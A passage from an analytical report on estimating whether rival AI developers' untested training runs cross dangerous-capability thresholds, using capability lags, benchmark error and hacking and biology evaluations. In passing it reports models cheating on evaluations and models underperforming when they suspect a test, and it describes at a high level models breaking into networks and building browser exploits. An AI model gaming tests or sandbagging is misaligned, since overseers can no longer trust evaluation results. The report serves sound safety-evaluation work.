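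The data are also old, ending in March 2025, and they exclude reasoning models, which have set every record on Epoch AI's index since then. If companies differ more in their reinforcement learning than in their pretraining, d is larger now than this study implies.

### Lags between the leading developers

More recent evidence comes from comparing release dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, without adjusting for compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how the index works. They assume that a model with capability C gets a score on benchmark b of

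σ(αᵦ × (C − Dᵦ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties at once makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. In late 2025, the ten best models were within 0.2 of each other on the original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 a year, so 0.2 was about 4 months of progress. Those ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

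The leaders were still close a year later, but their order kept changing. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. That put OpenAI about 4 months behind Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon about 7 months behind. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up with Fable 5.2.

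OpenAI's lag thus went from zero to four months and back to zero in less than four weeks. This swing reflects the timing of releases, not a change in the quality of OpenAI's methods. A company's measured position drops whenever a rival releases first and recovers with the company's own next model. An untested run is often that next model, so comparing A's new release with B's last one overstates how far behind B's run will be.

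### How much a developer's position changes

Comparing each model with the trend on its own release date avoids most of this problem. Epoch AI lists scores up to August 2026 and the trend line for the best models, so we can calculate how many months behind the trend each developer's main releases were. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records that define the trend, so its average lag is close to zero. The table covers six other developers, starting with each one's first reasoning model or, for xAI, Grok 3.

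| Developer | Main releases | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Average lag (months) | Standard deviation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 0.5 ahead | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 6 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

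If an observer knows only that B is one of these seven companies, d is the spread between their averages, which is about 3 months, as in the running example. An observer who knows which company it is can subtract that company's average lag. The remaining spread, shown in the last column, averages about 2 months. Part of it comes from chance in the run and noise in the score. A typical score has a 90% margin of error of about 2 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one month. So 2 months is a generous estimate of d for a developer with a known record.

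A forecast based on a developer's earlier models can still be badly wrong. Fable 5.2 was 5 months ahead of the trend, about 5 standard deviations better than Anthropic's ten earlier models in the table implied. OpenAI matched it almost at once, which suggests that much of the surprise was in the capability level developers share. Even so, a narrow bell curve fitted to Anthropic's history would have made such a model seem practically impossible.

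DeepSeek's main models fell further behind the trend with every release, from 2 months behind for R1 in January 2025 to 9 months for V4-Pro in April 2026. When a company's lag keeps growing, its last known lag is a better starting point than its average.

### How much of a lag is due to compute

These lags reflect both a developer's skill and the size of its training runs, and the two have different implications for an untested run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times its estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

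In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a log-odds increase of 0.79 across all models, or about 6 months of progress, and 0.47 among the larger models of major developers, or about 4 months. A 16-fold shortfall in compute would then account for a lag of 4.5 to 8 months. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7 months behind the trend when it came out, so its smaller compute budget could explain most of its lag, and possibly all.

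The regression is old, so its exact numbers deserve little trust, but the practical point doesn't depend on them. If a company that is usually 7 months behind starts a run as large as the leader's, an observer who subtracts the full 7 months will underestimate the run's capabilities. Someone who learns only that "a lagging developer" has an untested run should therefore ask how large the run is before concluding that it is far below the threshold.

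### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are easier to study than closed ones because anyone can test them. Estimates of how far they lag behind closed models in general ability range from 3 to 10 months, and much of the disagreement is about method.

Epoch AI's data put the best open-weight models an average of four, six or seven months behind the best closed models, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-draws of the benchmark data. This gave an average lag of four months, but the rule is lenient, since a model can "catch up" while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model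 to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The last of these is the right one to use with the probability model, because it measures capability by the trend. Entering the four-month figure as B's lag will put B's run too close to the threshold.

*How far behind are open models?* uses a method closer to the question of thresholds. It marks off scores on each of 17 benchmarks, usually at 5% intervals, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later. The study has about 110 such lags. The recent lag is about 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and about 8 to 10 months on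 the eight with private questions.

Few benchmarks test every model, so the analysts needed to judge whether the first model on record to reach a score really was the first. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make these judgments, then overruled it in some cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected. Some errors would make the gap look too large. Outside companies often host the open-weight models for private tests, sometimes with faults that lower their scores, and OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one private benchmark.

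A more important reason for the difference is probably that developers train, deliberately or not, on questions like those in public benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, for example, compares the Chinese open-weight model with several American ones on software engineering. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified (75% against 81%), but 36 points behind on a private test of translating programs into other languages (42% against 78%). Dangerous-capability tests tend to be private, so predictions of their results based on public benchmark scores will probably be too high for open-weight models.

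The lag also changes over time. The first-crossing study finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. It differs even among the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far.

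### Lags on hacking

Lags in general ability matter here only if they carry over to dangerous abilities. Hacking is the only dangerous ability for which several groups have measured lags.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and models get five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

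The second kind is a simulated corporate network that a model has to break into and move through without help. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. The gap therefore grew from 5 months on short tasks to more than 7 on a full attack. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, but a full attack is closer to what most thresholds describe.

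AISI combines these results into an estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. Two other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier.

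All these lags measure how long it took to match earlier models. GLM-5.2 matched in June what closed models could do in February, but an open-weight model won't necessarily match June's closed models by October. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat it. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on one test of building software exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. After such a jump, a four-month lag can correspond to a gap in ability that would have taken much longer to close at the old pace.

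A model that lags behind others can still be above a threshold. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, which lags by 6 to 7 months, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from patches that hadn't yet reached users.

### Whether developers move together

The other quantity to estimate is c, the correlation between two companies' developer effects.

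The followers' lags behind Epoch AI's trend are some evidence that they move together. Between the summer of 2025 and April 2026, xAI's lag grew from 2 months to 9, Alibaba's from 4 to 9, and DeepSeek's from about 5 in late May to 9. By August 2026 all three lags had shrunk by 1 to 3 months. Moonshot's also shrank between April and July. This suggests a positive c among these companies, so a crossing by one follower should raise the estimate for another by more than the basic formula implies. But two joint movements are very little data, and a change in the mix of benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

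Another possible sign of shared methods is that models fail in the same places. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their index predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on one that uses images. Gemini models did worse than predicted on the software benchmark and better on the image one. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. In the probability model, two developers can therefore have the same overall level but opposite developer effects on a particular skill.

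How methods spread gives a better idea of what c depends on. According to Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek and Google had reasoning models in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first, and Anthropic followed in February. With this method, OpenAI's o1-mini scored almost 8 points higher than the previous month's GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's R1 scored almost 7 points higher than the model DeepSeek had released less than four weeks earlier. So an advantage that began as OpenAI's developer effect became part of the shared level in about five months.

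Suppose A crosses the threshold because of a new method. A's result is weak evidence about a run that B finished in the same month, since that run probably didn't use the method. It is stronger evidence about a run that B plans to start in six months, which may well use it. For planned runs, some of the surprise included in A's developer effect in the statistical model should therefore carry over to B, with a delay.

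Companies can come to use similar methods in several ways, and each has a different effect on c:

- Published research reaches everyone, so it mostly raises the shared level. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress between the first and last periods in their data was worth 7.5 times as much compute.
- Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. This raises c for the two companies involved, and outsiders can often see who has moved.
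- Similar training data produces similar strengths and gaps. Public text is available to every developer, but expert-written material on a dangerous subject may not be.
- Training on a rival's outputs copies abilities directly, and only in one direction. If A is the rival whose outputs B used, A's crossing says more about B than B's crossing would about A. It matters which outputs B collected, since a million answers about programming won't teach a model much virology.

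Many developers start from someone else's open-weight model and do only the later training themselves. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. Two models with the same base share most of a training run, including whatever luck went into it. If one crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, the other needs a test even if its developer has a poor record.

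None of this gives a precise value for c. A reasonable starting point is 0.5 for pairs with a known close tie, such as A and a company that trains on A's outputs, and 0 for the rest. The choice changes B's probability in the running example by only 5 percentage points, so misjudging c matters less than misjudging B's lag by a few months.

### Whether a general lag applies to one dangerous skill

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

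These correlations overstate how closely abilities are linked among rival models. Any two benchmarks will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and that alone produces a high correlation. Epoch AI notes this, and adds that many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common. An observer comparing A and B wants to know whether the better of two models from the same month is also better at hacking, and the correlation for that comparison is probably lower. Individual benchmarks also vary in how closely they correlate with the overall index, from 0.46 to 0.96.

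When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. That raises the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.89 orders of magnitude. Developer effects mattered somewhat more, possibly because some companies had targeted mathematics. A company could likewise target hacking, perhaps without meaning any harm, since finding flaws helps in fixing them.

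Estimates conflict on whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 months behind overall and 4 months behind on hacking. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with lags of 4 months in general ability and 6 to 7 months on hacking, but it covered different models and dates and used different rules. Measured against Epoch AI's trend, GLM-5.2 is almost 9 months behind in general ability. Because the methods differ so much, a 2-month difference between two abilities could easily be an artefact, but it is still a fair guess at how much a single skill adds to d.

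There is much less evidence about models' ability to help with biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the results are evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability. A developer that removes dangerous biology from its training data could have a model that matches its rivals on every public benchmark but is a year behind them on this skill. AISI says its results on hacking can't be extended to other capabilities.

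### Plausible values of d

For a close rival or an established open-weight developer, the variation between releases suggests a d of about 2 months on general ability. Laggards are less predictable. Meta was 10.5 months behind the trend with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and 6 months behind with Muse Spark a year later. Over about the same period, Mistral's lag grew from 10 months to 15. Changes of this size suggest a d of about 4 months.

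A single dangerous skill adds roughly 2 months of variation. Because the two sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, 2 months becomes about 3, and 4 becomes about 4.5. The running example's d of 3 months is therefore sensible for a close rival and one dangerous skill, but too high for a broad index.

The last two columns show what these values mean for B if A is a leading developer and B lags it by 0, 6 and 12 months in the three rows, respectively. The other assumptions of the running example are unchanged. The lags are for runs of each developer's usual size. If B had as much compute as A, its lag would be shorter and its chance of being above the threshold higher.

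| Developer B | Usual lag (months) | d, general ability | d, one dangerous skill | B's chance after A crosses by 1 month | B's chance after A crosses by 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 0 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 57% |
| Open-weight developer | 4 to 9 | 2 | 3 | 4% | 13% |
| Laggard | 10 to 16 | 4 | 4.5 | Under 1% | 2% |

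## Error in the test that records the crossing

The last quantity in the probability model is m, the standard deviation of the measurement error, which is 2 months in the running example. If m were 6 months and developer A's model scored 1 month above the threshold, it would have a 28% chance of really being above the threshold, compared with 56% in the original example. The chance for developer B's run would fall from 33% to 24%.

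### Few attempts and few tasks

AISI let several models attack its simulated corporate network ten times each. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 attempts and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either model's long-run success rate precisely. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% interval for that rate is about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview.

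Suppose a threshold requires a model to succeed at least half the time. If an observer initially considers every success rate equally likely, the test results give GPT-5.5 an 11% chance of meeting that requirement and Mythos Preview a 73% chance. Narrowing the interval around a measured success rate to 10 percentage points either side would take about a hundred attempts, and a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

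Even a thousand attempts would measure success on only one network. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all questions of that type. A threshold usually concerns the second, which has a larger error:

error variance = b²/T + w²/(T × n)

Here T is the number of tasks and n is the number of attempts at each. The standard deviation of the model's success rate across tasks is b, and the standard deviation of single attempts around a task's own rate is w. With 6 tasks, 5 attempts at each, an average success rate of 50%, b = 0.3 and w = 0.4, the standard error is 14 percentage points. Ten times as many attempts at the same tasks would reduce it only to 12 points, while four times as many tasks would halve it to 7.

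AISI's suite of separate hacking tasks is weak at the difficult end because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, but a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six.

The lengths of those tasks are uncertain too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest tasks. If experts would need five hours for a task that AISI assumed would take ten, the model has shown less ability than its score implies.

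When a threshold compares a model with people, the sample of people adds another source of error. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with five human testers on 37 reasoning questions. The best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower bound is the 86th percentile. The small number of people contributes about as much to this uncertainty as the small number of questions, and variation between repeat runs contributes less.

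### How hard the tester tries

AISI limits each attempt in its hacking suite to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The limit also lowers scores. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six long tasks with the limit in place and solved it every time without it. If the threshold were reliable success on all six tasks, GPT-5.5 would cross it only without the limit.

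AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon on these tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated with the lower limit. Progress looks about 60% faster with the higher limit, which would reduce the difference to about 8 months. Both figures are far larger than the example's m of 2 months.

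The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a dangerous-capability threshold describes. No model that AISI tested finished the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

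Larger token budgets raise scores less on other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models with token budgets well above the usual ones on five benchmarks outside hacking. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics and on a broad set of expert questions. They rose by less than 1.5 points on two software benchmarks, whose usual budgets were already large, and hardly at all on a medical one. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work.

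A model's score also depends on the rules for submitting answers. On the expert questions, letting models keep trying added 25 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any submission is correct. That is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. But a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right, so the rule could overstate how much a model helps with biology.

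AISI warns that bugs in the test environment can stop a model from solving a task it is capable of. Cheating can make a model appear to solve a task it is not capable of, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A tester who reads only the final scores will miss both problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating.

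When a crossing comes from extra effort, the ordinary update fraction gives the wrong answer for B. Suppose A's model scores 5 months below the threshold on the usual budget, exactly as expected, and 1 month above it on a much larger one. This shows that the larger budget helps more than expected, not that A's model is unusually good, and B's run would probably benefit from that budget too. B's run has a 59% chance of being above the threshold if it would gain the same 6 months, and a 33% chance if it would gain only 3. The smaller gain is more plausible for a company that lags, because AISI finds that newer models make better use of extra tokens.

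An observer who doesn't know the budget can also mistakenly compare A's high-budget score with a trend fitted to low-budget scores. Some of the gap between A's score and the trend then comes from the larger budget.

Models can also score below their ability when they suspect a test, so a failure to cross is weaker evidence than a crossing.

### From a test score to help with real harm

A test can accurately measure how well a model performs its tasks and still be weak evidence of how much harm the model could do. Biology is the clearest comparison because researchers have measured both how well models answer questions and how much they help people in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

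*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that summer with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

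Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% without AI) and tended to get further through each procedure. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

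With nine completions, the trial can't exclude a substantial effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old, so the result is poor evidence about what a current model can do, though it is better evidence about the gap between results on question sets and results in practice. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI would finish, about five times the actual rate.

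Part of the gap comes from the users. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The results for computer-based work are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A model could cross a threshold defined by this kind of result without making anyone much better at hands-on laboratory work.

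The choice of criterion can change the verdict even within one study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model and others using only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used.

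The model crossed the threshold in all four fields by one criterion, which required experts to rate its instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases. The shares ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A stricter criterion required the model to improve the plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. The model met it only in the radiological field. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the stricter finding rests on experts' guesses about what would work.

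The comparison group also affects what a test can show. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices get more help from the company's Beam model than from Kimi K3, a rival's model. This comparison measures the extra risk from releasing Beam, but it can't establish whether Beam is below a fixed threshold, because Kimi K3 might be above that threshold. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant.

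GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, but only eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing written, simulated and laboratory studies, and says that lone actors, organised groups and insiders gain different things from a model. A crossing on a test of novices may therefore show little about how much the model would help a trained team.

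### "Demonstrated" and "not ruled out"

Because of these problems, testers may be able to say only that a model's danger is "not ruled out". As an invented example, suppose testers demonstrate the ability in 60% of models above the threshold and wrongly report demonstrating it in 2% of those below. A demonstrated crossing then has a likelihood ratio of 60/2, or 30. If they report "cannot rule out" for 95% of models above the threshold and 40% of those below, that finding has a likelihood ratio of 95/40, or about 2.4.

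These ratios apply to the model that the tester examined. To get to B, the observer has to average over the chance that A's model really is above the threshold:

P(B above) = P(A above) × P(B above, if A is above) + P(A below) × P(B above, if A is below)

In the running example, B's run has a 44% chance of being above the threshold if A's model truly is, and a 12% chance if it isn't. The table assumes the finding depends only on which side of the threshold A's model is on.

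| Finding about A's model | Likelihood ratio for A's model | Chance that A's model is above | Chance that B's run is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | None | 18% | 18% |
| Crossing demonstrated | 30 | 87% | 40% |
| Tester tried and failed to demonstrate it | 0.41 | 8% | 15% |
| Crossing not ruled out | 2.4 | 34% | 23% |
| Crossing ruled out | 0.08 | 2% | 12% |

The ratio of 30 for A's model shrinks to about 3.1 for B's run, and the ratio of 2.4 shrinks to 1.4. Even a perfect test of A's model would give a ratio of only 3.7 for B's run. If the report gives no score, a demonstrated crossing is therefore close to the strongest evidence that A's model can provide about B's.

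A "not ruled out" finding from a cautious test barely changes the estimate for B, although it may be a good reason for A to add safeguards. If the tester rules the ability out instead, A's model is almost certainly below the threshold, and B's chance falls by a third.

The 40% rate for models below the threshold will also rise as models become too capable for the available tests. A tester can rule out an ability only with tasks that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If no test is hard enough, the tester has to report "not ruled out" for every model. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the finding is no evidence about A or B.

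### Errors that every model shares

The basic formula assumes that each test's error is independent, but some errors affect every model that takes the same test. If the questions leaked onto the public web, several companies may have trained on them. If the pass mark is too low, every model can pass more easily than intended. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that wrong answer keys have a similar effect. An automated grader can also introduce shared errors. McFadyen and colleagues used one small model to grade the expert questions for all six models, so any systematic mistake by the grader could affect all six.

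Suppose the test has a shared error with a standard deviation of q. The update fraction for B's true capability becomes

k = s² / (s² + d² + r² + m² + q²)

With q = 3 months, k falls from 0.48 to 0.38. A's narrow crossing then raises B's chance of being above the threshold to 29% rather than to 33%.

However, the same error makes B more likely to pass the same test. A's result raises the chance that B's run scores above the threshold from 22% to 39%. An observer could correctly predict a second crossing and still be wrong to treat it as strong confirmation. This kind of error can count towards s if the aim is to predict scores on that test, as with the human times behind METR's horizons. Estimating real ability requires a separate term for the error, because further scores on the same test can't remove it.

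The next table gives the chance that an untested developer's run has crossed the threshold, after one or more other developers' runs have each scored 1 month above it. In the last column, every test has its own error of 3 months.

| Developers that crossed | All took the same test | Each took a different test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 32% | 35% |
| 10 | 37% | 52% |

Ten crossings on one test provide little more evidence than two crossings on two different tests, as long as the two tests have mostly separate sources of error. Two question sets drawn from the same leaked textbook, or two trials that both supply the laboratory, would share much of their error.

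Hiding a test's questions from developers prevents errors caused by leaks, but the pass mark can still be too low. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Ways to reduce the error

Better statistics can get more out of the results that testers already have. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend a hierarchical model much like the one for developers, with tasks in place of companies:

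successes on task j ~ Binomial(attempts, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Each task has its own success rate pⱼ, and these rates vary around a common average μ, with σ measuring the spread. The analysis pulls each task's estimate towards μ, most strongly for tasks with few attempts. Luettgau and colleagues designed it to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

The result is a range of plausible success rates, from which a tester can calculate the probability that the model is above the threshold. This avoids treating a score of 25.1% as dangerous and 24.9% as safe when the threshold is 25%. It also keeps the largest group of questions from dominating the overall estimate. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is 78%, while the hierarchical estimate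 is about halfway between the two subjects' scores. If the threshold were 75%, only the plain average would count as a crossing.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on tests in which AI models carry out tasks. With hierarchical models, the estimated benefit of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than with a method that resamples whole groups of tasks. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group similar questions, because ten versions of one question aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. This reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

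Repeating tests takes a lot of compute, so it helps to choose which ones to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a procedure that uses the results so far to choose the next question to repeat, which takes fewer samples than repeating every question equally. AISI's optstop tool similarly keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops elsewhere. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that 20 runs limited to a million tokens are enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But new models also solve new tasks, and it is hard to predict which ones. A threshold often depends on those tasks.

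None of these methods can correct a test that measures the wrong thing. They would estimate more precisely how well a model answers virology questions, but how much it would help a novice in a laboratory would remain just as uncertain. Kearns partly addresses this problem by estimating abilities from many benchmarks at once, with a separate allowance for error in each. The estimates predict scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method that ignores measurement error. This helps with faults specific to one benchmark, but not with a fault shared by all written tests.

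An independent retest can catch more errors if the second team changes the tasks and the set-up. Rerunning the same questions mainly reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts. AISI took part in a joint exercise by several national institutes to study how such choices affect tests of AI agents. Earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could alter the results a great deal.

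A retest of A's model is most valuable when the first result might be an outright mistake. If there is a 20% chance A's reported crossing came from a scoring fault and contains no information, B's chance of being above the threshold is about 30%. A sound retest would move that chance towards 33% if it confirmed the score, or back towards 18% if it found a fault.

If the first result is probably sound, testing B is a much better use of the money. After A's crossing, B's capability has a standard deviation of 4.6 months. A second test of A's model, with an independent error of 2 months, would reduce that only to about 4.55 months, while one test of B's finished model, with an error of the same size, would reduce it to 1.8 months.

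## What happened to other developers' models after recorded crossings

If the probability model is right, after developer A's model crosses a threshold, comparable runs at other companies should turn out to be above it more often than observers had expected. Past crossings give a few chances to check this. Dates matter a great deal because a rival's model can cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to the inference.

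If B had already trained its model when A announced the crossing, and a later test puts B's model above the threshold too, that result supports the inference. A crossing by a new model that B trains a year later is very weak evidence for it. In the running example, B's expected capability is 5 months short of the threshold and advances by one month each month, so a model trained a year later has a 90% chance of being above the threshold even if nobody ever tests A's model. B may also have read A's research, hired A's staff or trained on A's outputs during that year.

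Release dates don't reliably separate these cases, since companies often hold a finished model for weeks or months. The order of announcements can also mislead, because a company that tests late may have been the first to have a model with the capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before other people had a model this good at hacking.

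AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI hadn't defined finishing the attack as a capability threshold in advance, but it is a clear line that no earlier model had crossed, which makes it a useful test case.

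The threshold is also fairly low, because the simulated network has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In its GPT-5.5 system card, published on 23 April, OpenAI reported that the model finished the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it before release. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had finished it. By May, AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The two figures for GPT-5.5 don't conflict. If its true success rate were 20%, ten attempts would produce one success or none 38% of the time, and three or more 32% of the time.

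The two announcements came sixteen days apart. A company can't train a leading model, tune it and have outside institutes test it in that time, so OpenAI must have finished most or all of the GPT-5.5 run by 7 April. OpenAI also had little opportunity to copy Anthropic's model, which had not been released to the public. GPT-5.5 was therefore very nearly what this report calls an untested run on 7 April, and it turned out to have crossed the same threshold.

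The case still supports the inference less than it seems to, because even before hearing about Mythos Preview, many observers would have given OpenAI's next model a good chance of finishing the attack. OpenAI was a close rival, with an average lag near zero.

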